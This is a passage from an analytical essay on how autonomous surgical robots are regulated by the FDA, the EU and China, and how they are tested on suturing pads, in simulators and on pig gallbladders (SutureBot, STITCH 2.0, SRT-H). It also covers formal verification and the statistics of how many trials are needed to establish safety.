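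That seems proportionate for a camera. A bad movement can hide the surgical field at an awkward moment, and in principle the lens can touch tissue, but the surgeon sees a wrong view at once and can take hold of the camera. Lee and colleagues put Senhance, another robot with automated camera control, at level 2, and Maestro would probably be at the same level.

In June 2024 the FDA (2024) still classed Maestro in Class I, under the regulation for operating tables and their accessories. Nine months later it was a Class II device with a camera that moved by itself, but its stated use, holding and positioning instruments during keyhole surgery, had hardly changed. Read literally, that wording would also cover an arm that pulled tissue aside without instructions on where to pull it.

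### What the FDA said in August 2026

Heather Agler is a deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices and cleared ScoPilot. In a presentation on 4 August 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) warned developers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification: "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (premarket approval). Agler advised them to approach the agency early. A company that formally requests advice before applying can expect written feedback within about 70 days.

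The slides name six risks that autonomy may introduce:

- The machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.
- The patient may come to harm, for instance through uncontrolled bleeding.
- Users may distrust the system and reject sound actions.
- The system may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions.
- Clinicians may fall into automation bias.
- With less to do, users may lose track of the patient or the device.

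Agler lists human factors testing, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm as possible mitigations. Most of these measure how large a risk is. If a study of automation bias found that surgeons miss one bad stitch in five, someone would still have to redesign the robot so that a missed stitch does less harm.

Agler gives no threshold at which autonomy turns a Class II device into one that needs a PMA. The slides give Maestro as an example of a device with machine learning, "autonomously moving the camera". Moon Surgical's 510(k) summary describes the same function as one in which the surgeon remains in control of the camera's position. Both descriptions are defensible, since the surgeon picks the tool and the software steers the camera. Manufacturers therefore have considerable room to present an automated function as assistance.

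### Would the generative AI paper reach a surgical robot?

On 18 August 2026, two weeks after Agler's talk, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The centre took comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk by how independently the software acts and how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing a person towards an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Lenz compares the scheme to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, since less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to hurt someone.

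On the paper's grid, a robot that sewed bowel under a surgeon's supervision would sit on the third step for independence and near the top for severity. Rating severity is an improvement on the levels of autonomy, which rank a hair-harvesting robot above one that cuts the prostate. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, points out that the FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III. A developer could therefore place its robot correctly on the grid without knowing whether it needed premarket approval.

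The AquaBeam robot acts under supervision and its actions have serious consequences, but the paper excludes it because it does not use generative AI. It is unclear whether the paper covers a robot run by a vision-language-action model, which is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces the robot's next movements. Developers often build such a model by adapting one already trained on large collections of images and text.

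The definition quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers models that imitate the structure of their input data to generate "derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio, text and "other digital content". Motor commands are not content in the everyday sense, so a manufacturer could argue that its robot falls outside the definition.

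The more sensible reading is that the paper covers a robot controlled by an adapted language model. Some vision-language-action models produce movements in the same way that a language model produces words, one coded unit after another, and the commands are digital. An earlier FDA document also defined a device of this kind more broadly, as one in which generative methods or models are integral to its output or functionality. A robot controlled by an adapted language model would meet that definition whatever form its output took. The FDA's interest in "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out tasks of several steps, also supports this reading. However, the paper seems to be aimed mainly at conversational and advisory software. As of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

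Some of the tests proposed for generative AI devices would work poorly for surgical robots. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes "shadow deployment", in which a device runs during real care without affecting it. A suturing policy could receive the camera feed while a surgeon sews and generate its own movements for comparison, but the tissue would respond only to the surgeon's needle. If the policy would have pulled a little too hard on the first stitch, the camera would not show how that changed the tissue for the second, so the test would not reveal small errors that build on one another. Shadow deployment could show that a policy recognises a situation correctly, but not that it can finish a row of stitches.

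The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is easier to defend for a program that drafts advice, which a doctor can reject, than for one that cuts tissue. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

### Updating a learned policy

A manufacturer that improves a learned policy after sale ordinarily needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them.

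A manufacturer's plan for changes has three parts, set out in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. The first part describes the intended changes. The second specifies how the manufacturer will carry out and test each one, with acceptance criteria chosen beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

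Maestro has such a plan. When the FDA (2025) cleared a new version in June 2025, it also cleared two future changes to ScoPilot. Moon Surgical may retrain the model on new data so that it recognises known types of tool more accurately, including more brands of them. It may also add cautery hooks, which surgeons use for electrosurgery, to the tools that the camera can follow. The retrained model must perform equivalently on the same kinds of test as before. Users get a release note and a new manual, and a Moon employee installs the software. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, or makes a major change to the intended use, it has to file again.

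This works well for a model that recognises tools. The manufacturer can run the old and new versions on a stored set of videos and compare the scores. A policy that moves the instrument is harder to check, because stored video has the same weakness as shadow deployment. The manufacturer would have to run the robot again for every update, at least on phantoms or ex vivo tissue.

A plan for a suturing policy might allow retraining on demonstrations from more hospitals while keeping the stitch, tissue and tool the same. The protocol could require each new version to sew a fixed number of fresh specimens, with limits on misplaced stitches, peak force and takeovers. It would need limits for each kind of specimen as well as for the total, because a policy could get worse on swollen bowel but improve enough on healthy bowel to raise its average performance. As calculated earlier, 300 stitches without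 a misplaced one can rule out only error rates above about 1%, and the manufacturer would have to repeat that test for each new version.

Some changes do not belong in such a plan. For example, an update might let the robot sew a whole row of stitches after one approval, when the original version required the surgeon to approve each stitch. Even if the robot performed every stitch exactly as before, the surgeon's job would have changed, so the evidence that supported the clearance would no longer match how the robot is used.

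### Europe and China

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, usually assesses any device above the lowest class. The regulation has no direct counterpart to the 510(k). Every device needs a clinical evaluation, for which the manufacturer can sometimes use data from an equivalent device if strict conditions are met.

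The regulation's classes are I, IIa, IIb and III, and its classification rules do not mention levels of autonomy. However, one rule puts in Class III, the highest class, any powered treatment device with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples. A robot that examines the bowel and decides where to stitch is somewhat like a closed-loop system, though a manufacturer could argue that measuring the position of tissue is not diagnosis. If a notified body rejected that argument, the robot could move into Class III because of its automation, much as Agler warned could happen in the United States.

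Robots certified under the older European rules have extra time to move to the current ones, until 31 December 2027 for Class III devices and certain implants and until 31 December 2028 for most other devices. The extension applies only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose, so a company cannot add a substantial automated function under an old certificate.

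The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. The provider must manage risks and data quality, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and there must be a way to stop the system in a safe state, which is difficult when a needle is halfway through the bowel. As with the American change plans, changes that the provider specified in advance and that formed part of the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

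These duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 August 2028. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It might therefore exclude much of STAR's stitch planning, but it would cover a policy trained by imitation learning.

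China also has three device classes, and its national regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, reviews Class III devices itself. Robots that control surgical instruments generally fall in that class, so a system like da Vinci is classed higher there than in the United States. The regulator's 2022 guideline on AI devices separates updates that change the algorithm from those that only retrain it on new data, and treats retraining as a major change if performance shifts significantly. In July 2025 the regulator announced measures to speed up innovative devices, including medical robots.

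### Small steps or full approval?

Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep". Each 510(k) compares a device with one already on the market, called the predicate, so a series of modest changes can lead to a device that nobody would have called equivalent to the first. Maestro went from a table accessory to a self-moving camera in this way. Neither that step nor the addition of cautery hooks seems alarming. But if an arm that follows a tool is the predicate for one that holds tissue under tension, and that arm is the predicate for one that adjusts the tension during a cut, the reviewer at each stage compares the new arm only with the previous one.

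There are also serious arguments against requiring PMA for every automated function. Lee and colleagues expect the time and cost to favour large companies and leave specialties with small markets further behind. Requiring PMA for a self-moving camera would use money and reviewers' time on a question that bench and cadaver tests can largely answer. There is no good evidence yet that introducing automation in small steps has injured patients. Lee and colleagues counted how robots reached the market but did not track patient outcomes.

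In a draft proposal, Guzman and colleagues sort devices into three risk tiers and require De Novo or PMA and randomised trials for the highest. Stricter requirements for riskier devices make sense because surgical errors are often irreversible, but the draft applies this principle inconsistently. It places "semi-autonomous" devices in both the moderate and high tiers. It lists Versius, which the surgeon controls from a console, as high risk, but Maestro, which moves by itself, as moderate risk. It also leaves the required number of procedures blank.

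AquaBeam's authorisation suggests that strong evidence does not depend on the PMA route. Its manufacturer ran a randomised trial, and the FDA decided the De Novo request in about eight months. A recent 510(k) clearance for the same robot took almost nine months (FDA, 2026). Both periods include any time the company spent answering questions but exclude the years of work before filing. Even so, they make it hard to argue that De Novo review is inherently a bottleneck.

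The FDA should require a new classification when the surgeon no longer approves each irreversible act. Under that rule, a robot that sews a row of stitches after one approval would need a new classification, even if every stitch resembles one that a cleared device already makes, but a camera that follows a tool would not. De Novo would let the FDA write special controls for the stitching function, including a test of whether surgeons notice a fault and stop the robot in time, which AquaBeam's controls lack. Later manufacturers could still use 510(k), but they would have to pass the same test. PMA makes more sense where nobody can yet specify controls with confidence, such as for a learned policy that dissects close to a bile duct or a large artery.

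The FDA's decision on a knee robot now in trials may show when it requires a PMA instead of a 510(k). The agency cleared a semi-autonomous version of the Monogram system by 510(k) in March 2025, and the system's owner, Zimmer Biomet (2026), is testing a version that it calls "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous". MedTech Dive reports that the company plans to launch it in late 2027 or early 2028. Agler's warning suggests that this version could need a PMA. But the TSolution One has milled bone by itself under a 510(k) for years, and Zimmer Biomet could name it as the predicate.

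## Tests in simulation and on artificial tissue

Developers usually test an automated surgical function in a simulator or on a phantom before they use it on real tissue. If the robot drops a needle in these tests, nobody is injured and the delay is only a minute. Developers can also recreate the same wound for the next attempt or to test a rival design.

Even phantom trials are slow. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that a team has to calibrate the robot and cameras for each task, reset the scene by hand after every attempt, and run trials one after another because it has few robots. Many surgical robots move their instruments with cables, which behave slightly differently from one machine to the next, so a second laboratory may not get the same result. A simulator avoids most of this work, but researchers have to check that success in the simulator predicts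 success on a robot.

Most of the phantom experiments described here used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of da Vinci that lets software move the arms.

### The stages of a stitch

To sew a single stitch, a robot has to pick up the needle, pass it from one gripper to the other, drive it through both edges of the wound, pull the thread through without tangling it, and tie a knot. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SutureBot*, and Hari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH 2.0*, tested robots on the soft pads that trainee surgeons practise on. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SurgicAI*, built a simulator for the same job. Their criteria for success differ:

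| Stage | What makes it hard | Examples of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | The needle is thin and slippery, and a gripper reaching for it can pinch the tissue underneath | Wu and colleagues: gripper within 1 mm and 10 degrees of the planned grasp, and touching the needle |
| Handover | The needle can twist when the first gripper lets go | Wu and colleagues: within 2 mm and 15 degrees of the planned grasp |
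| Insertion | A small error in height or angle moves the entry point, and the tissue then hides the needle | Haworth and colleagues: needle through both walls of the wound within 120 seconds |
| Pull-through and thread management | The thread keeps changing shape and can catch on the needle or a gripper | Haworth and colleagues: needle free and back at its starting position within 60 seconds. Hari and colleagues: thread tight and untangled |
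| Knot tying | One gripper has to wrap the thread around the other, which then catches the loose end | Haworth and colleagues: loose end pulled tight through the loop within 120 seconds |

None of these criteria measures how hard the robot pulled on the tissue, so a robot could pass every stage and still leave a stitch that a surgeon would want to redo. Haworth and colleagues say future work needs to measure tissue trauma, thread tension and the depth of each bite.

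### SutureBot

SutureBot is a dataset and a standard test for learned suturing. People teleoperated the research robot to record 1,890 demonstrations: 628 of picking up and handing over the needle, 310 of driving it and pulling it through, and 952 of tying the knot. In 454 of the demonstrations, the operator started from a failed attempt and recovered, so that a policy could learn to do the same.

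Like SRT-H, the control system has an upper policy that chooses the next task and a lower one that moves the instruments. Haworth and colleagues compared four models as the lower policy. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) is a fairly small model that they trained only on the suturing data. The other three are vision-language-action models whose developers had already trained them on large general datasets. Each model attempted ten stitches. When a model failed a stage, a person reset the scene so that it could try the next stage.

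| Model | Pickup and handover | Insertion | Pull-through | Knot | Whole stitch without help | Mean error at entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 1.5 mm |
| π0 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 1.9 mm |
| GR00T N1 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 2.3 mm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | Not available |

ACT completed three of ten stitches, close to the roughly 26% expected from multiplying its success rates on the four stages (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9). Pull-through was its weakest stage, at 40%. Even a robot that succeeded at each stage 95% of the time would finish only about 81% of its stitches, so good results on separate stages are weak evidence that a robot can sew a whole row.

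When a person replaced the upper policy and chose each task, ACT completed only two stitches out of ten, so the upper policy doesn't seem to have been the problem. Extra training on about 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, didn't clearly help π0.

SutureBot's best-known result is a 59% to 74% reduction in needle entry error when the policy is given a target. The team marked target points on the pad in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. A user selected those points on the camera image, and the team then switched the ultraviolet light off so that the ink wouldn't appear in the policy's camera images. Afterwards they measured how far the stitch was from the mark. With coloured dots drawn on the camera image at the chosen points, ACT's mean error at the entry point was 1.3 mm, compared with 3.2 mm without a target, and π0's was 1.0 mm, compared with 3.9 mm.

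That baseline is weak because a policy without a target receives no information about where the user wants the stitch, so its error partly depends on where the demonstrators placed theirs. The improvement was statistically significant for π0, but for ACT the team reports only a significant reduction in spread compared with having no target. Exit points remained less accurate, with errors of 2.0 mm for ACT and 2.4 mm for π0, perhaps because the models retain no earlier images and the needle is hidden while inside the pad.

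Still, the result is useful for supervision because the surgeon can approve a specific entry point and exit point before a learned policy starts moving the robot.

Small changes to the scene caused large drops in performance. ACT completed no stitches on wound shapes that were not in its training data, none under dimmer light from the side, and none when the team swapped the tools between the two arms. With the tools swapped, it picked up the needle in one of ten attempts, down from nine. Haworth and colleagues say performance was well below that of expert surgeons and expect it to fall further with imitation blood or real tissue.

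In April 2026, a follow-up by Nelson, Chen and colleagues, *Open-H-Embodiment*, tested whether more surgical data would help. They gathered 780 hours of video and robot movements from more than 50 institutions, trained a model called GR00T-H on them, and then trained it further on the SutureBot demonstrations. GR00T-H completed 5 of 20 stitches, while ACT and two other models completed none. The gap was largest at insertion, where 12 of GR00T-H's 20 attempts were still in progress, compared with four of ACT's.

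ACT had succeeded three times out of ten in the original study. Since then, the instruments had worn, which changed how their cables moved them, and the team had replaced the wrist cameras with slightly different ones. Nelson and colleagues conclude that broad training makes a policy more resilient to such changes, which also happen in hospitals. These changes also make it hard to compare scores across papers, even when they share a robot design, a pad and a dataset. A manufacturer that tested only with new instruments could get a bench result that no longer held a few months later.

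### An engineered alternative

STITCH 2.0, from the University of California, Berkeley, follows steps that its programmers wrote, but uses neural networks to find the needle and the wound in camera images. It builds a three-dimensional model of the wound from two cameras and spaces six stitches along the wound. Each time before it handles the needle, it measures the needle's position several times and combines the measurements with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. After each insertion, both grippers sweep the thread to the front of the needle to keep the thread from tangling.

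Hari and colleagues ran 15 trials of six stitches each. On average, the robot placed 4.87 stitches before a failure and closed 74% of the wound. Individual stitches succeeded 87% of the time. Of the 11 failures, five were bad insertions, three were misaligned needles and three were thread problems. Without the thread sweep, the average fell to 2.87 stitches.

When the team let a person correct up to two failures per trial, for example by untangling the thread or replacing a dropped needle, every trial reached six stitches. This is good evidence for supervised autonomy, but the conditions were easier than in surgery. The person stepped in after a failure had become obvious, and the robot was stitching a pad, so the failure couldn't harm a patient. On a bench a person can also reach in by hand, whereas in keyhole surgery the surgeon would have to make the same correction with instruments through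 small openings.

The robot needed 99 seconds per stitch, and Hari and colleagues estimate that a surgeon needs 5 to 10. At those rates, the 24 stitches that join a bladder to a urethra would take the robot about 40 minutes and a surgeon two to four. The robot spent almost two thirds of its time estimating the needle's position.

The gap between STITCH's 87% and SutureBot's 30% does not show that engineered systems are better, because STITCH doesn't tie knots and it sewed a straight, raised wound that faced cameras mounted outside the body. Its developers expect noisier measurements from a surgical endoscope, whose two lenses sit close together.

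### Needles and threads in 2026

Most systems reach straight for the needle, which doesn't work if tissue or gauze is in the way. In *Reeling It In*, Huang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had the robot grasp the thread instead. The software reconstructs the thread's shape from two camera views and picks a point close to the needle but clear of the tissue. The robot lifts the thread at that point, and its two grippers then take turns moving down the thread until one reaches the needle.

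The team ran 20 trials in each of four set-ups. The robot succeeded in 19 trials with a short, raised thread, 19 with a longer and lower one, 14 when the thread had loops, and 13 when gauze and silicone partly covered the thread and needle. It nearly always caught the thread at first. Most failures came later, when slack let the needle drift out of reach, the gripper took two strands at once, or the thread snagged on the gauze. The gripper did not visibly pinch the pad in any of the 80 trials.

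The criterion for success in these trials was lenient, since the gripper only had to come within 10 mm of the needle, ten times the distance that Wu and colleagues allow for a grasp. The method was also not fully automatic, because a person had to put the points along the thread in order.

*Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (Huang, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same laboratory, addresses failures that occur after the first grasp. Its method continuously updates the estimated shape of the thread while the grippers move, whereas the earlier method used a single view. In hard set-ups, the robot reached the needle in 14 of 15 trials with live updates and in 7 of 10 without them. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in favour of the new one would occur by chance about 16% of the time. In easier set-ups, the earlier method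 did slightly better, succeeding in 18 of 20 trials against 13 of 15 for the new one. The robot also tightened existing knots in 28 of 30 trials, but the team had no earlier result for comparison.

Robots often have difficulty judging depth when they handle thread. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap robot arm that does the job of an assistant who holds the trailing thread between stitches. Four learned policies each made 20 attempts to grasp a thread that a person held still above a silicone pad, with success rates of 50% to 75%. Most failures came from reaching too far or not far enough. More demonstrations did little to reduce those errors, which suggests that the cameras limited performance, not the amount of training.

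### Proving that a policy stays inside its limits

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish how a program behaves for every input within a stated range, whereas trials show only how it behaved in the cases tested. Pore, Corsi and colleagues applied it to a simulated kidney operation in which a robot lifts a layer of fat to expose a tumour (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, 2021).

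Through reinforcement learning, the policy tried out movements and adjusted itself to earn a higher score. It lost points whenever the arm touched an organ or the tool left a safe workspace, which was meant to keep the tool away from hard structures such as the spine and ribs.

The policy receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open, the positions of the tool and its target in three dimensions, and the distance between them. In each direction it can move the tool half a millimetre forwards or backwards, or keep it still. It gives every option a score and favours the highest. The property to prove is that near an edge of the workspace, the policy always scores a movement across that edge below a permitted one:

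*a*ₖ ≤ *x*ₖ ≤ *b*ₖ for every input *k* ⇒ *y*(out) < *y*(in)

Here *x*ₖ are the inputs, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the limits of the range under test, and *y*(out) and *y*(in) are the scores of the forbidden and permitted movements. The verification works like this:

1. The software takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer through the network, the lowest and highest value that each score could take.
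2. If the highest possible *y*(out) is below the lowest possible *y*(in), the property holds for the whole range. If the lowest possible *y*(out) is above the highest possible *y*(in), the property fails throughout it.
3. If the two intervals overlap, the software splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

The result is a violation rate, the share of the original range in which the property fails. Pore and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This holds only if the tool is no more likely to be in the failing parts of the range than elsewhere. If those parts lie along its usual route, the probability of a violation could be much higher than the rate.

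Even if a proof of this kind holds, the robot could still injure a patient. The proof covers the network and the numbers it receives, and in a simulator those numbers are correct. The team assumed that the positions of the organs and the tumour were known from scans made before the operation, but soft tissue moves. Measurements of the instruments are imperfect too. In STITCH 2.0, the estimated position of the needle's ends was sometimes wrong by up to 5 mm. A policy that obeyed the proven rule could therefore move the tool out of the workspace if the tool wasn't where the software estimated it to be.

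The property also doesn't cover force, so the robot could tear the fat without leaving the workspace. The method suits small inputs, and Pore and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification scales badly as inputs grow. The input here is eight numbers, whereas one colour image from SutureBot's endoscope contains about 1.6 million.

A more practical option for large learned policies is a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks the robot's behaviour while the robot is running and can intervene. For the kidney task, a monitor could check each commanded position and block any movement that would leave the workspace. Engineers would then have to verify only the monitor. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes such a design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, with a formally verified monitor that stops the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. The paper warns that stopping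 is not always safe, and this also applies to surgical robots. A surgical monitor would also need accurate position measurements, preferably from a sensor that the policy does not use.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones included formal verification, explicit safety constraints and evaluation aligned with regulation.

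### How far to trust a simulator

Simulators are good for comparing designs because developers can change one thing and hold everything else constant. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy learns better if it first trains on surgical video that has no record of the robot's movements. With the number of full demonstrations fixed, this initial training raised average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%. Such a clean comparison would be difficult on a physical robot when its instruments wear out between trials.

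Traditional simulators calculate movement from physical laws, and engineers have to specify properties such as the stiffness of each material. They also simplify the procedures they simulate. In SurgicAI, the thread bends realistically, but the needle passes through holes already marked in the phantom, so the simulator gives little information about how tissue resists a needle or tears around it.

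Cosmos-Surg-dVRK instead learned from recordings. It takes a camera image and the policy's next 12 movements, and predicts the next 12 video frames. The policy responds to the last frame, and the cycle repeats. To check the predictions, Zbinden and colleagues tested three policy models, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks, both in the simulator and on the robot. Success rates in the two settings correlated at 0.72 when people judged the videos and 0.76 when software did. The simulator is therefore good enough to rule out weak candidates before using the robot.

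The simulator isn't accurate enough to estimate how often a robot will fail. It overstated success by 14 percentage points when people judged the outcomes and by 15 when software did. In some videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. Agreement between simulated and physical results also varied by task, and by the human ratings it was weakest for handover, with a correlation of 0.47. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies of reinforcement learning that had paired simulated and physical tests. Success rates on hardware ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher, so developers cannot apply a standard correction.

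In principle, simulation is also the best place to practise handling rare events. Developers can start a thousand trials with a dropped needle or a blocked camera and see what the policy does. But a learned simulator may be least reliable in these cases, because its training data include few recordings of them. When Zbinden and colleagues trained a version only on successful attempts, it overstated success by 32.5 points because the data contained too few failures for it to predict them. A physics-based simulator can produce only the complications its engineers thought to include.

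Bleeding, tearing and smoke are especially hard to simulate. Zbinden and colleagues write that even advanced simulators that include cutting, suturing and cauterising do not realistically model tissue made of several materials. Nelson and colleagues built a newer video simulator that covers nine kinds of robot, but its predictions were less accurate for real tissue than for bench scenes. They attribute this to changing light, reflections from wet surfaces, deforming tissue and instruments that block the view. A video model could also show realistic bleeding without calculating the rate of blood loss.

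This limits simulated tests of dissection more than simulated tests of suturing. When a robot cuts in the wrong place, blood may cover the boundary it was following, and smoke from electrosurgery may hide the instrument. The policy then has to choose its next movement from a worse image. Silicone pads don't reproduce these effects, because they have no blood vessels and don't tear or burn as living tissue does.

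## Tests on animal tissue outside the body

Researchers usually test surgical robots on ex vivo tissue after silicone models and before live animals, because organs from a slaughterhouse tear and burn much as a patient's do and vary in shape. The best-known ex vivo test is of SRT-H, a learned system that Kim and colleagues trained to clip and cut the duct and artery attached to a pig's gallbladder. SRT-H completed the task on all eight gallbladders in the test.

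### The SRT-H gallbladder study

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, whose laboratory built SRT-H, divided the operation into three large parts: separating the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the duct and artery (the part SRT-H does), and taking the gallbladder out.

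*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides that part into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls on it. It then places three clips and makes one cut on each of the two tubes. After each clip or cut, it returns its instrument to a starting position, which accounts for eight of the 17 tasks.

The system's two policies work in a loop, which *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes in detail:

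1. Every three seconds, the upper policy takes the five most recent images from the endoscope. It produces an instruction for the next task, a corrective instruction (such as moving the right arm to the right), and a flag that shows whether the robot needs correcting.
2. If the flag is on, the lower policy receives the corrective instruction. Otherwise it receives the task instruction.
3. The lower policy combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.
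4. When the robot needs a new clip or a different tool, it pauses while a person fits one.

The team trained both policies on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders. The dataset that Hansen and colleagues later published is slightly larger, with more than 18,000 demonstrations lasting about 20 hours. Two research assistants recorded it, and one of them handled 31 of the 34 organs. Neither was a clinician, but a surgical resident had trained them. In about 5,200 demonstrations, the assistant began with an instrument in the wrong place and then recovered.

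Because a tube can be cut only once, the assistants used clips with the latch disabled and stopped the scissors before they closed. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition of each task. Software then added the closing movement to the recorded cuts. The policy's training data therefore included thousands of approaches to a tube but few actual cuts.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight test organs. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Videos from Kim and colleagues show it recovering after the gripper missed the gallbladder, after the clip applier overshot its target, and after the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once. In tests, the upper policy chose the right task 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but it chose the right one of 18 kinds of corrective instruction only 70% of the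 time. A wrong correction usually does little harm while the instrument is still approaching a tube, because another instruction follows three seconds later, but no later instruction can undo a cut to the wrong tube.

The team also changed the robot's starting position and added dye that looked like blood, and the robot still performed well, according to The Robot Report. Removing the cameras on the instruments may matter more, because the da Vinci instruments that hospitals use do not have them. A commercial version would need either new instruments or a policy that works without the cameras. Zbinden and colleagues report that a version with only the endoscope succeeded in seven of nine attempts at single tasks, with one failure in placing a third clip and one in cutting the duct. Nine attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate.

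Kim and colleagues compared the robot with one expert surgeon. They modified the instruments so that they could not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The robot moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene, and called the result an early indication that the robot was getting on par with an expert. That is a fair description of its smoothness, but the comparison could not show whose clips would have held, which matters more to a patient. One surgeon is also a small sample.

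### What people did before the robot started

The organs arrived with the gallbladder attached to the liver and its duct and artery buried in tissue. Hansen and colleagues report that, for the training organs, people separated this tissue until the duct and artery were both plainly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. They discarded about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery branched or crossed the duct. They clamped the open end of the duct to keep bile from running out, and they used the robot's third arm and a rack to hold the organ nearly upright in front of a stationary endoscope. The test organs were presumably prepared in a similar way, since the policy was trained only on scenes like these.

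Kim and colleagues' phrase "without human intervention" is accurate for the clipping and cutting. People reloaded clips and changed tools, but nurses do that in an ordinary operation, and nobody had to correct the robot. However, someone had already exposed two separate tubes in each organ before SRT-H began, and the most feared mistake, bile duct injury, usually begins during that earlier step. In the classic case, the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, often because inflammation or unusual anatomy has confused the view, and then clips and cuts it. The cystic duct in the specimens ended in a clamp, so its junction with the main bile duct also seems to have been missing, and the robot could hardly have caused that injury.

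### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the robot's true success rate on organs like these is *p*, and that the eight operations were independent. The chance of eight successes in a row is then *p*⁸. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p*⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

Eight successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above about 69%, so the robot could still fail in three operations out of ten. A robot that failed in one operation out of ten would succeed in all eight in 43% of such studies.

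The eight operations show that a learned policy can get through a long sequence of tasks on varied tissue, which was uncertain after the results on suturing pads. Ji Woong Kim, the lead author, said that the work shows AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy", according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, but eight operations are too few to establish that.

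For rare failures there is a shortcut, the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 0.3% of keyhole gallbladder removals, with most published estimates between 0.2% and 0.5%. To rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, a developer would need about 3/0.003 = 1,000 operations without a failure. A single failure pushes the number up by more than half:

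| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5.5% | 53 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,580 |

The operation, rather than the task, is the right unit to count. Counting each of the 17 tasks in eight successful operations separately would give 136 successes and overstate the evidence, because tasks on the same organ are not independent. They share its anatomy, lighting and preparation, and a badly placed first clip leaves less room for the second. An organ with two conveniently spaced tubes makes all 17 tasks easier. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robot that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes, correctly treats each windpipe as an independent unit and the seven attempts per windpipe under each condition as repetitions.

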